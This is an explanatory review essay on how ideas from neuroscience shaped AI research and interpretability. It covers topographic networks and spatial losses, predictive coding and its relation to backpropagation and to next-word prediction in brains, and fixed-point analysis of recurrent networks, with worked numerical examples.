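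The main explanation for such maps is that they keep wiring short. A long connection takes up space, uses energy and delays the signal, so it is more efficient to keep neurons close together if they exchange many signals. *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019) cites a 2001 result by Alexei Koulakov and Dmitri Chklovskii, who reproduced V1's orientation maps with a simple mathematical model that minimises wiring.

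Neuroscience and machine learning had exchanged this idea before. In 1982 the Finnish engineer Teuvo Kohonen turned the principle behind brain maps into an algorithm, the self-organising map. Each unit $j$ on a grid has a list of weights $w_j$. For each input $x$, the program finds the best-matching unit $c$ and moves it and its neighbours towards the input:

$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \epsilon \, h(j, c) \, (x - w_j)$

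Here $\epsilon$ is a small step size and $h$ shrinks with distance from $c$ on the grid, so nearby units end up with similar weights. Engineers used the algorithm to lay out large collections of data, and neuroscientists still use it to model cortex, as in *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*. But these models usually arrange features that a researcher chose or that another network had already learned.

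### Training a network on a sheet of cortex

Hyodong Lee, Eshed Margalit, Daniel Yamins and colleagues wanted a network to learn its features and its map together. Their first version, in 2020, developed face patches. Margalit, Lee and colleagues, in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization* (2024), extended the method to V1 as well:

1. They took an 18-layer convolutional network and gave the units of each layer, except the first, fixed positions on a flat sheet. Units that respond to the same part of the picture went near each other. The sheets' sizes came from human anatomy, with 13 square centimetres for the layer that stands for V1.
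2. A convolutional network reuses its weights across the picture, so most layouts could never become smooth. The researchers therefore used an already trained copy to improve the layout, swapping units to bring together those with similar responses to striped patterns. They then froze the positions and reset all the weights to random values.
3. They trained the network on ImageNet without labels, adding a spatial loss $SL_k$ for each layer $k$ to the usual task loss:

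$L = L_{\text{task}} + \sum_k \alpha_k SL_k, \qquad SL = 1 - \text{corr}(r, D), \qquad D_i = \dfrac{1}{d_i + 1}$

For each pair $i$ of units in a small neighbourhood, $r_i$ is the correlation between their responses and $d_i$ is the distance between them.

4. They compared the finished maps with recordings from macaque V1 and scans of eight people.

Suppose three units lie in a line, with pairs at distances 1, 2 and 3, so $D$ is 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. If the pairs' responses correlate at 0.6, 0.27 and 0.1, the correlations decrease almost linearly with $D$ and the loss is almost zero. If the correlations of the closest and farthest pairs are swapped, the loss is 1.93.

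The 2020 version used the average of $|r_i - D_i|$ instead, so each correlation $r_i$ had to equal its $D_i$. On a small sheet all the distances are short and every $D_i$ is close to 1, so this loss would force all the units to respond almost identically. The newer loss only requires correlations to fall as distance grows.

The table compares the V1-like layer with the same network trained without the spatial loss, a self-organising map given hand-picked features, and macaque V1. The ranges cover results from different random starting points.

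| | Sharply tuned units | Smoothness of orientation map | Pinwheels per squared column spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| With spatial loss | 20–31% | 0.64–0.83 | 2.0–2.3 |
| Without spatial loss | 35–50% | 0.28–0.39 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Self-organising map | 0% | 0.92 | 3.7–4.5 |
| Macaque V1 | 45% | 0.68 | about 3.1 |

The spatial loss produced a far more realistic map but left fewer units sharply tuned. It also lowered object-recognition accuracy from 48.5% to 43.9%. In a later layer, the number and size of category-selective patches did not differ significantly from those in people. But the network also had patches for objects, which were absent from the human scans, and a large patch for places lay between its patches for faces, an arrangement not found in people.

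A smooth map is weak evidence that the network resembles the brain, because the loss directly rewards smoothness. The pinwheels and the number of patches are better evidence, since the loss has no term for them. Even so, Margalit and colleagues chose the weight $\alpha = 0.25$ because it gave the best match with cortex. It is more impressive that a single value worked for several measures in two very different regions.

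The loss has no term for wiring either. To test the wiring explanation, the researchers computed how much fibre it would take to connect the active clusters in one layer to those in the next. Networks with a stronger spatial loss needed less fibre but recognised objects less accurately. This is consistent with the idea that the cortex trades performance against wiring, but the evidence is indirect.

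### Does the map change what the network learns?

In 2022, Nicholas Blauch, Marlene Behrmann and David Plaut built a model that represents wiring explicitly. Their network penalized long connections and allowed only excitatory connections between areas, and it too developed regions for different categories. When Margalit and colleagues tested a version of it, the category maps were as smooth as those in people but had more than twice as many patches. Blauch's model is the closer test of the wiring explanation, but the spatial loss gives the better match so far.

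Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, fitted a self-organising map to the representations of an ordinary trained network without changing the network. The map separated animate from inanimate things and large objects from small ones, and regions for faces and scenes also appeared. An ordinary network's representations therefore already contain much of the large-scale structure, and a smooth layout makes it visible. This also suggests that face and scene regions could be parts of one continuous map instead of separately specified modules.

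Training with a map does change the representation. Margalit and colleagues found that the spatial loss cut its effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions over which activity spreads, from 27.8 to 13.2. The figure for human cortex was 16.7. Single units also matched single voxels better, an improvement that did not show up in ordinary encoding models, which use more flexible regressions.

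Later tests on other parts of the visual system have had mixed results. *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) produced pinwheels for the direction of motion, like those in the motion area MT. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* removed the weight sharing of convolutional networks, and its networks better reproduced how people's recognition of an object depends on where it appears. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* found that the Margalit network reproduced the division between animate and inanimate things, but not a map on the side of the visual cortex that follows how people act on objects.

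A preference for smoothness is a good explanation of why similar neurons cluster in visual cortex, but a much less complete one of which maps form and where. Topographic models also have a practical use that ordinary networks lack. Electrical stimulation affects neighbouring neurons together, so predicting its effects requires knowing which neurons are neighbours. To predict these effects, *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) matched sites in a topographic network to electrodes in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex.

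### Penalising wiring to make networks readable

*Topoformer* (2025), which brought local wiring to a language model, argues that its spatial organisation makes the brain "more naïvely interpretable" than an artificial network. If so, a network with short wiring might also be easier to interpret. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, built a training method at MIT expressly for this purpose, called brain-inspired modular training. Leaving out a small term for the units' biases, it minimises

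$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum d \, |w|$

where the sum covers all connections, $w$ is a connection's weight and $d$ is its length. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 3 costs as much as a weight of 1.5 over a distance of 1. Training can get stuck with a few long connections, so every 200 steps or so the program also swaps units within a layer if this shortens the wiring.

The results are easy to see on small problems. One network had to compute two formulas, one from the first and third inputs and the other from the second and fourth. After training, its wiring diagram showed two separate parts, one per formula. Accuracy often fell only slightly, such as from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits, although the error on one formula rose about tenfold.

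Seeing a network's parts was not always enough to explain them. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 (as on a clock with 59 hours) developed three visible modules, which Liu and colleagues compare to voters in a majority vote. But removing one module cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, and a true majority vote among three should lose much less accuracy without one voter. Changing the starting weights by about a millionth also produced noticeably different wiring, though the network was still tree-like.

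In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether the method helps a program find circuits in a digit classifier, such as the units that detect closed loops. The search was only about 2% faster than in an ordinary network, and training took about one and a half times as much memory. But the circuits reproduced the full network's output much more closely than an ordinary network's circuits did. For detecting straight lines, a plain penalty on large weights, which ignores the units' positions, did about as well, with an error of 1.38 compared with 1.33 for modular training. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having fewer strong connections rather than from where the units are. Liu and colleagues had tested the method only on toy problems and left open whether it would work on large models.

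### Maps in language models

In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) added Margalit's spatial loss to a small transformer and placed each layer's 784 output units on a 28-by-28 grid. They shuffled the positions differently in each layer because the model could otherwise satisfy the loss by passing the same spatial pattern from layer to layer.

In TopoLM, units that preferred nouns and units that preferred verbs formed separate clusters, as in human fMRI scans. On a standard measure of clustering that runs from −1 to 1, the human map scored 0.96, TopoLM 0.48 and an ordinary model 0.11. After the researchers blurred the activations to imitate an fMRI scanner, TopoLM rose to 0.81, but the ordinary model also rose to 0.60. Some of the apparent match with the brain therefore comes from the blurring. TopoLM's noun and verb clusters were strong for concrete words and weak for abstract ones,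 as an earlier brain-imaging study had suggested.

The map cost TopoLM five points on a grammar test and two on Brain-Score, but it gained three on a set of language-understanding tasks.

Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, smoothed the weights instead of the responses. Their loss compares each layer's sheet of weights $C$ with a blurred copy $C'$:

$L_{\text{topo}} = -\dfrac{1}{N} \sum_i \dfrac{C_i \cdot C'_i}{\lVert C_i \rVert \, \lVert C'_i \rVert}$

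This loss is lowest when blurring changes little, which happens when neighbouring units have similar weights. It works in both image networks and language models. In one comparison, accuracy fell by 3% with this loss and by 6% in Margalit's network, but the two networks had different training goals.

The clearest gain was in efficiency. Neighbouring weights became partly redundant, so Deb and colleagues could shrink the mapped layers of a small language model by 80%, and the whole model by 19%, with little loss of performance when the map was strong. Removing small weights also harmed the mapped networks less than ordinary networks. They conclude that topography improves interpretability too, but they did not test this.

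### Are the maps any help to a person?

In the most direct test so far, a workshop paper titled *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained small image transformers with a similar weight-smoothing loss. Single units were about as selective with the loss (0.236 on a scale from 0 to 1) as without it (0.234), and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

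The researchers did find a difference when they tested groups of units. For each of 20 classes, they took the 16 units that the class activated most and copied their activations into the network while it processed a picture of something else. Compared with copying 16 random units, this changed the output 1.68 times as much in an ordinary network and 2.79 times as much in the topographic one. Ranka and colleagues call these groups topographic clusters, but they chose the units by activation, not position. The units in the topographic network were only 6% closer together than those in the ordinary network, which were spread almost at random. The map may have concentrated the units' influence, but it did not put them in a patch that a person could easily pick out.

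Arranging a large model's units in a map need not make it perform worse. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model that handles images, sound and text, using a spatial loss with the units laid out on one continuous sheet. The resulting model, Topo-Omni, scored 43.8% on a test combining all three kinds of input, compared with 43.7% after the same training without the spatial loss. It developed clusters for faces, voices and language, but no clear pinwheels. Suppressing the 10% of its vision units most selective for faces nearly abolished face identification and largely spared other categories.

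AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a functional localizer allows similar ablations in a model without a map. The map makes it easier to show where the units are and to imitate a brain lesion, but the localizer identifies the units with or without a map. The researchers also used Topo-Omni to propose new human brain networks for animals and natural landscapes, and found matching responses in fMRI data. These results come from one dataset, and the researchers say a version of the model without a map could also have generated the proposals.

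None of these studies tested whether people understood the same network better with a map than without one. Judy Borowski's group had run that kind of test on synthetic images of single units. So far, the evidence that maps help people understand a model is mostly that the pictures look orderly.

If the only goal is readability, it may be better to arrange the units after training, as Doshi and Konkle did, because this leaves the model and its accuracy unchanged. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) shows such maps for ordinary language models, with the units of each layer sorted by whether they respond mainly to a language, a topic or an abstract pattern. In the model OLMo-2-7B, the three groups separate as training proceeds. In the Gemma 4 models, which also take images and sound, this structure appears only in the first layers. The paper doesn't describe how the maps were made,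 so other researchers cannot yet reproduce them.

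## What did predictive coding contribute, and to which field?

Predictive coding is the theory that higher levels of the brain predict the activity of lower ones, which pass on only the errors. Language models also learn by predicting, in their case the next word, but some of the resemblance comes from the name. People use "predictive coding" for this theory of the cortex, for an algorithm that trains networks, and more loosely for any system that learns to predict its next input. GPT-2 fits only the loose sense, because its layers do not pass on only errors and it learned by ordinary backpropagation.

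*Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) traces the idea to engineers, who saved bandwidth by transmitting only the difference between one video frame and the next. In 1982 neuroscientists proposed that the retina does something similar. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to be about equally bright, so a cell can signal less by encoding only how a point differs from its surroundings. David Mumford extended the principle to the whole cortex in 1992, but did not simulate it.

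### Rao and Ballard's model

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard supplied the simulations in 1999. In the simplest linear case, with two levels, $x$ is the activity of the lower level (the pixels of an image, say), $r$ is the activity of the higher level, and $U$ holds the weights of the downward connections. The higher level predicts $Ur$, so the error is $e = x - Ur$. The network reduces the summed squared error $\lVert e \rVert^2$ in two ways. For each image it first adjusts the higher level's activity:

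$r \leftarrow r + k_1 U^\top e$

Once the activity has settled, it changes the weights, much more slowly:

$U \leftarrow U + k_2 \, e \, r^\top$

Here $k_1$ and $k_2$ are step sizes. Suppose two pixels have the values 3 and 1, and one higher unit predicts both with weights of 1. If $r$ starts at 0, the errors are 3 and 1, and the squared error is 10. With $k_1 = 0.25$, the first step raises $r$ to 1, which leaves errors of 2 and 0 and a squared error of 4. Further steps take $r$ to 2, where the errors are 1 and −1 and their effects on $r$ cancel. The squared error is now 2, and only changing the weights can reduce it further. With $k_2 = 0.1$, the weights become 1.2 and 0.8, and the squared error falls to 0.72.

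The full model has more levels, so $r$ also moves towards a prediction from the level above. The model relies less on noisy signals and penalises large activities and weights. *Hierarchical Predictive Coding Models in a Deep-Learning Framework* (2020) notes that error units never send signals down the hierarchy and representation units never send them up.

Jiang and Rao (2021), in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*, relate the model to two more familiar ones. When $r$ starts at zero, the first step multiplies the input by the upward weights, as a layer of an ordinary network does. Unlike an ordinary layer, the model then corrects the result in later steps. If the penalty on activity favours sparseness, a single level of the model becomes Olshausen and Field's sparse coding.

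In Rao and Ballard's 1999 model, a "prediction" is an estimate of the lower level's current activity, not its future activity. They trained this model on still photographs, while other versions made predictions over time.

Rao and Ballard's main result concerned endstopping, in which many V1 neurons respond strongly to a short bar but much less when the bar extends beyond the small part of the scene that normally drives them. In photographs of nature, a short piece of edge usually belongs to a longer one, so the higher level learns to predict long bars well and short ones badly. The error units therefore respond more to short bars. In the simulation, long bars cut the response of 28 of the 32 error units by more than half. When Rao and Ballard disconnected the feedback from the higher level, only 5 of those 28 still showed such a drop.

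The model reproduced endstopping without being fitted to recordings of endstopped neurons, which makes the match more impressive. But Rao and Ballard acknowledged that inhibition between neurons in the same area could produce some of the same effects, and part of the feedback in their equations can be rewritten as such inhibition. Endstopping alone therefore cannot show that feedback carries predictions.

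Jiang and Rao describe more direct evidence from rodents. Some neurons in the upper layers of V1 respond when what a running animal sees doesn't match its movement, and the auditory cortex learns to suppress responses to sounds that the animal's own movement produces. It is harder to establish that the cortex subtracts predictions from its input. If it does, a well-predicted stimulus should almost silence the error neurons, yet some experiments have found sustained, precise responses to expected stimuli. *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* (2026) treats the question as open, since weaker responses to repeated stimuli might instead come from adaptation or sharper tuning. There is good evidence that the cortex compares input with expectations, but much less that it does so with Rao and Ballard's wiring.

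### PredNet

William Lotter, Gabriel Kreiman and David Cox introduced PredNet, a video network based on the theory, in *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning* (2016). Each layer makes a prediction and sends the error upwards, while other connections carry information down. Unlike the 1999 model, PredNet predicts the next frame. After the network was trained on video from a car, a decoder could estimate the steering angle from its activity, although the training had not involved steering.

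PredNet also reproduced effects that nobody had trained it to show. In 2018 Eiji Watanabe and colleagues found that a PredNet trained on ordinary video predicted rotation in the "rotating snakes", a still picture that people also see as turning. In 2020 Lotter and colleagues reported that PredNet showed endstopping and the flash-lag illusion, in which a moving object seems to be ahead of a flash that appears right beside it.

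These results show that learning to predict video can produce brain-like responses. They provide less evidence about the theory's proposed wiring, because PredNet departs from it. PredNet's higher layers predict the processed errors that arrive from below, whereas Rao and Ballard's higher levels predict the lower level's activity. PredNet also learned by backpropagation instead of Rao and Ballard's local weight rule. *PreCNet* (2020), a later video network, returned to the 1999 arrangement but still shortened the exchange between levels, which in Rao and Ballard's model continues until the activity settles.

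Other researchers added the feedback to image networks. *Predify* (2021) adds it to existing deep networks, and *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (2021) reports that it made a network respond to edges that people see even though they are not in the image. These networks are useful as models of vision, but mainstream image and video systems have not adopted the design.

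### An alternative to backpropagation?

*On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* explains that backpropagation is hard to imagine in a brain because the change to a weight in one layer depends on activity in all the later layers. A synapse presumably has access only to signals near it. In *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, Whittington and Bogacz (2017) showed that a predictive coding network can closely approximate these weight changes with a local rule.

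In this version the predictions run from the input towards the output. According to *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, if only the input is fixed, the errors fall to zero and the units settle at the values an ordinary network would compute. To train the network, the researcher also fixes the output at the correct answer and lets the activity in between settle. Each weight then changes in proportion to the activity at one end of its connection and the error at the other.

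A chain of three units shows when this matches backpropagation. Let both weights be 1, the input 1 and the correct output 3. An ordinary pass gives 1 at the hidden unit and 1 at the output. The output error is 2, and backpropagation changes the two weights in the proportion 2 to 2. In the predictive coding network, the hidden activity $h$ settles where it minimises

$(h - 1)^2 + (3 - h)^2$

which is at $h = 2$. Both errors are then 1, and the weights change in the proportion 1 to 2, so the algorithms disagree.

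If the network gives the output error only a hundredth of the weight, the second term becomes $0.01(3 - h)^2$. The hidden activity then moves only slightly, to about 1.02, and the proportion becomes 1 to 1.02. The two methods also nearly agree when the output is already almost right. In general, the approximation works when fixing the answer hardly changes the activity. But the error signals are then tiny, which could be a problem for noisy neurons.

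In 2020 Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Buckley matched backpropagation exactly by holding every prediction at its first-pass value while the errors settle. In the example, both methods give 2 and 2. However, each neuron would have to store its earlier activity while its current activity changes, and nobody has shown that cortical neurons do this. The standard scheme also assumes that upward and downward connections have matching strengths. Predictive coding gave neuroscientists a serious proposal for how the cortex might learn, but the closer it comes to backpropagation, the more it depends on such assumptions. Engineers still train almost all large networks with backpropagation.

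### Does the brain predict the next word?

Language models made it possible to test for prediction during ordinary listening. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein, Zada and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine people with epilepsy as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers represented each word by a fixed list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and used these lists to predict activity at 160 electrodes. The predictions were better than chance from about 800 milliseconds before the word began. They were still better than chance when the team gave each word random numbers instead and left out repeated pairs of words.

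When GPT-2 guessed the wrong word, the patients' brain activity before the word matched the guess, and their activity afterwards matched the word they heard. Surprising words also produced more activity about 400 milliseconds after they began. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains, like language models, constantly predict the next word and compare their prediction with the word that arrives.

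Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, tested for longer-range predictions using fMRI scans of 304 people listening to stories. They predicted brain activity from GPT-2's activations for the current word, then added its activations for seven upcoming words. Accuracy improved most, by an average of 23%, when this window ended eight words ahead, or about three seconds into the future. The best distance was longer in frontal regions than in temporal ones, as a hierarchy of predictions would suggest, although the difference between two of the regions compared was only about one word.

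Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offered a different explanation for why language models fit brain data. They used 97 representations of language, taken from word lists, language models, translation systems and grammatical taggers, to predict fMRI responses in five people listening to podcasts. Representations that were better at predicting the next word also fitted the brain better, with a correlation of 0.85. But fit to the brain also correlated strongly with how useful a representation was for reconstructing the other 96, and with how well it could reconstruct one from an English-to-German translator. The correlation with German translation is not evidence that listeners translate into German, so the correlation with next-word prediction is not by itself evidence that they predict the next word. Antonello and Huth argue that next-word prediction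 is one of many ways to discover generally useful features.

They also compared layers within a language model. The late layers predict the next word best, but in nearly every voxel they explained less of the brain's activity than the middle layers. A defender of predictive coding could reply that the brain predicts meanings, whereas the last layers specialise in choosing an exact word. That reply is reasonable, but whoever makes it can no longer argue that better next-word prediction means a better model of the brain.

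### Activity before the word

Goldstein's finding seems harder to explain by useful features, because the brain activity comes before the word. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that this activity may be a response to the previous word rather than a prediction of the next one. In a Sherlock Holmes story, "Sherlock" often comes before "Holmes". Just before "Holmes" begins, the brain is still processing "Sherlock", so a regression can use the numbers for "Holmes" to predict the activity that "Sherlock" caused.

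To test this, Schönmann and colleagues replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, which cannot predict anything. The numbers for a coming word still predicted the sound before it, and did so better when the word was predictable. They found the same with Goldstein's podcast. The effect remained when they left out repeated word pairs, and also when they subtracted from each word's numbers everything the previous word's numbers could predict.

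The same problem applies to GPT-2's wrong guesses, because GPT-2 computes each guess from the preceding words. Brain activity that reflects only those words could therefore also match the guess.

In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) asked whether the brain represents a word in the same way before and after hearing it. They used Goldstein's recordings and about ten hours of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field, from each of three people. A regression fitted to activity 300 milliseconds after words began also worked on activity before the words, but only within a window of at most 400 milliseconds. This result disappeared when the researchers removed the correlation between earlier and later activity.

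Adding the next word to the model helped only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, roughly when the next word arrived. Adding the previous word helped immediately. The brain evidently retains words it has heard, but there was no sign in this test that it activates words before they arrive. Azizpour and colleagues suggest that Caucheteux's slower fMRI signal may have captured predictions of the broader context instead.

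The two critical studies disagree on one point. Azizpour and colleagues removed correlations between the numbers assigned to neighbouring words, found that the early signal survived, and took this as evidence that such correlations did not cause it. Schönmann's test with sound shows that this correction is not enough. Azizpour's comparison could also miss the brain's representation of an expected word if it differs from that of a heard one.

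Listeners may still predict upcoming words. Schönmann and colleagues stress that reading times and brain responses depend on how predictable a word is. But these responses come after the word and might reflect the effort of fitting it into the sentence. Better evidence would be brain activity that, before a word is heard, carries more information about it than the preceding speech does. Schönmann's MEG data did not show this. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, calls for experiments that intervene instead of relying on correlations. Even clear evidence that the brain predicts the next word would not show that it uses Rao and Ballard's wiring, since GPT-2 predicts words without it.

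This work gave neuroscientists a practical way to measure how predictable each word in a recording is. Goldstein's team asked 50 people to guess each of the podcast's 5,113 words. The guesses were right 28% of the time on average, and GPT-2's estimates of each word's predictability correlated at 0.79 with those from the human guesses. Collecting human guesses for a whole audiobook would be impractical, but a language model can supply a probability for every word. Neuroscience gained this measure from AI, and its usefulness doesn't depend on the theory of predictive coding being right.

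### What interpretability took

Interpretability researchers have taken very little from predictive coding. Their explanations of models rarely involve error units or predictions from higher layers, largely because of how transformers are designed. When a standard transformer processes a token, information passes from earlier layers to later ones, and no later layer sends back a prediction for an earlier one to subtract. The training program, which is separate from the network, computes the error between the model's output and the real next token. A probe might find that a model has learned to represent how surprising the latest word was, but this would not show that its layers exchange predictions and errors.

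Anthropic's diagrams of circuits in language models contain "error nodes", which stand for the part of the model's activity that the diagram doesn't explain, not for prediction errors as in predictive coding.

Among interpretability methods, sparse autoencoders come closest to being derived from predictive coding, because they developed from sparse coding, which is a special case of Rao and Ballard's model. But sparse coding predates that model by three years, and the standard sparse autoencoder omits the repeated error correction central to predictive coding.

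## What came of describing computation as movement through a space of activity?

In the worked example of Rao and Ballard's model, the higher unit's activity rose from 0 to 1 and then towards 2, where it stopped changing. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Neuroscientists have long used the theory of fixed points, part of dynamical systems theory, to explain how groups of neurons compute, and they later applied it to trained artificial networks.

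In this theory, the space with one axis per neuron or unit is called state space. A network's activity at any moment is a point in that space, and as the activity changes, the point traces a path called a trajectory. An attractor is a fixed point, or a set of them, that activity returns to after a small push. The approach suits recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, so their activity depends on what it was a moment earlier.

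### A running total stored as a position

Suppose two units update each other by this rule at every step:

$h_1 \leftarrow 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2, \qquad h_2 \leftarrow 0.25h_1 + 0.75h_2$

Between inputs, the sum of the two activities stays the same, and the difference between them halves at each step. If an input of 2 arrives at the first unit, the activity goes from (2, 0) to (1.5, 0.5) to (1.25, 0.75) and settles at (1, 1). If an input of 4 then arrives at the second unit, the activity jumps to (1, 5) and settles at (3, 3). Every point where the units are equally active is a fixed point, and together these points form a line attractor. The position along the line stores the running total of the inputs, which is now 6.

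An eigenvalue $\lambda$ says how much the network multiplies activity in a given direction at each step. Here it is 1 along the line and 0.5 across it. In a single direction, with input $x_t$,

$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$

so after $k$ further steps an input $x$ still contributes $\lambda^k x$. If $\lambda = 1$, all of it remains after ten steps. If $\lambda = 0.9$, then $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so about 35% remains.

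In a large network, a line attractor may curve gently through a space of hundreds of dimensions. It is a simple case of a neural manifold, the low-dimensional surface on which a population's activity mostly lies. Sebastian Seung proposed in 1996 that the brain uses a line attractor to hold the eyes still, with each position on the line representing a direction of gaze.

### Finding the fixed points of a trained network

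Seung worked out a mechanism by theory. A network that has learned a task by training may use any mechanism, and nobody knows in advance which. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, gave a general method for finding out:

1. Train a recurrent network on a task and record its trajectories.
2. Start from many points on those trajectories and search for states where the activity hardly moves. If $F(x)$ is the velocity of the activity at state $x$, the search minimises $q(x) = \frac{1}{2}\lVert F(x) \rVert^2$, which is zero only at a fixed point.
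3. Near each point found, replace the network with a linear approximation, whose eigenvalues show which directions hold information, which lose it and which push the activity away.

The search also finds saddles, fixed points that attract activity from most directions and repel it along one or a few. Running the network alone would not reveal them, because the activity moves away from them.

One of Sussillo and Barak's networks had 1,000 units and had to store the latest pulse, +1 or −1, from each of three input lines, which makes eight possible memories. The search found 26 fixed points, of which eight were attractors, one for each memory. Most of the others were saddles between two memories. When they gradually strengthened an input pulse, the activity passed closer and closer to a saddle and then crossed over to the new memory.

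Another network had to report the average of the last two pulses. It stored them on a plane of points where activity drifted very slowly, with only two true fixed points. An approximate attractor is good enough if the task ends before the drift matters. Machine learning also contributed to this work, because two of the three main networks learned with an algorithm that James Martens and Ilya Sutskever published in 2011.

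### Choosing by motion or by colour

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, applied the method to two macaques watching moving coloured dots. A cue told the monkeys whether to judge the direction of motion or the colour. The researchers recorded from 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements. Most of these neurons showed mixed selectivity, so the researchers analysed the trajectory of the whole population's activity.

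Strong motion pushed the population's activity in the "motion" direction even when the monkey was judging colour. This push was larger than the one from medium-strength motion when the monkey was judging motion, yet it hardly affected the monkey's choice. Many neuroscientists had expected the brain to filter out the irrelevant information before it reached prefrontal cortex.

Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the same task and searched for its fixed points. They found two line attractors, one for each context, and each line ended in two stable points, one for each choice. A brief pulse of motion or colour pushed the activity partly along the line and partly away from it. The pulse's lasting effect was the distance the activity had moved along the line once it settled back. For a pulse $b$, that distance is $s \cdot b$, where $s$ is a direction they call the selection vector.

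Suppose a motion pulse is (0.5, 1, 0) and a colour pulse is (0.5, 0, 1). The three numbers are the sizes of the push along the line, in the motion direction and in the colour direction. Both pulses first move the activity 0.5 along the line. If $s = (1, 0.5, -0.5)$ in the motion task, the motion pulse ends at $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ and the colour pulse at $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. In the colour task the last two entries of $s$ have the opposite signs, so the motion pulse ends at 0 and the colour pulse at 1. In both tasks the irrelevant pulse enters the network but has no lasting effect on the activity's position along the line.

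The network reproduced the main features of the monkeys' population activity, but its motion and colour signals persisted to the end of a trial, while the monkeys' signals faded before then. In one monkey, the colour signal also looked more as if the brain had filtered it early.

Mante has since helped to show that other mechanisms fit these recordings too. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted two types of model directly to the neural data. One kept the inputs fixed and let the recurrent dynamics change with the task, as in the 2013 network, while the other kept the dynamics fixed and let the inputs change slightly. Both explained the data about equally well. The trained network was valuable for suggesting a mechanism nobody had considered for this task, but the recordings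 do not show that monkeys use it. Measuring the inputs to prefrontal cortex would be a better test. Mante's group had found no consistent change in one monkey's motion area, though the second type of model needs only subtle changes.

### Counting good and bad words

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues extended the method to language processing in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). They trained four kinds of recurrent network to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. The activity of single units looked inscrutable as a network read a review, but two or three dimensions captured about 90% of the variance in the network's activity.

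The team found about 500 approximate fixed points in each network, lying along a curve. Words such as "delicious" moved the activity one way along this curve, words such as "mediocre" moved it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction kept information for about 1,000 tokens (an eigenvalue of 0.999). An average Yelp review has 175 words, so about 84% of the first word's effect would remain at the end. The next slowest directions kept information for about 100 tokens, so about 17% of the effect would remain.

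So the networks mostly counted positive and negative words. Their accuracy supports this, since a simple classifier that ignores word order did nearly as well as the best network on Yelp reviews (93.4% compared with 95.8%) and beat all four networks on film reviews.

The explanation is still incomplete. The linear approximation was off by only about 10% for a single step, but the errors built up over a review, so it classified reviews much worse than the real network did. Counting positive and negative words also can't handle phrases like "not bad". A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), used artificial reviews in which "not" reversed the next four words and "extremely" strengthened the next one. The trained network again had a line attractor, along with directions in which activity faded faster, and these tracked how long each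 modifier applied.

Researchers still use the method on text classifiers. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort text into $N$ categories typically store their evidence on an attractor with $N - 1$ dimensions, so the attractor is a line for two categories and a triangle for three. Interpretability researchers borrowed this useful method from neuroscience, although its mathematics came from outside both fields.

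### Parts that several tasks share

Animals do more than one task, but training them on many takes years. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo trained each of their networks on 15 tasks common in neuroscience (*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, 2024). In one task, the network had to remember a direction and then respond in that direction, and in another it had to respond in the opposite direction.

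Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks shared a mechanism by gradually changing the input that signals one task into the input that signals the other, and searching for fixed points at each step. For tasks that required remembering a direction, a ring of fixed points shifted smoothly without breaking up, so the tasks evidently used the same ring attractor. They call such reusable parts dynamical motifs. Motifs also appeared in noiseless networks nearly ten times as large, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

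When units could not have negative activations, each motif depended on a particular cluster of units, and silencing a cluster mainly harmed the tasks that used that motif. When activations could be negative, the clusters still existed but no longer corresponded to individual units.

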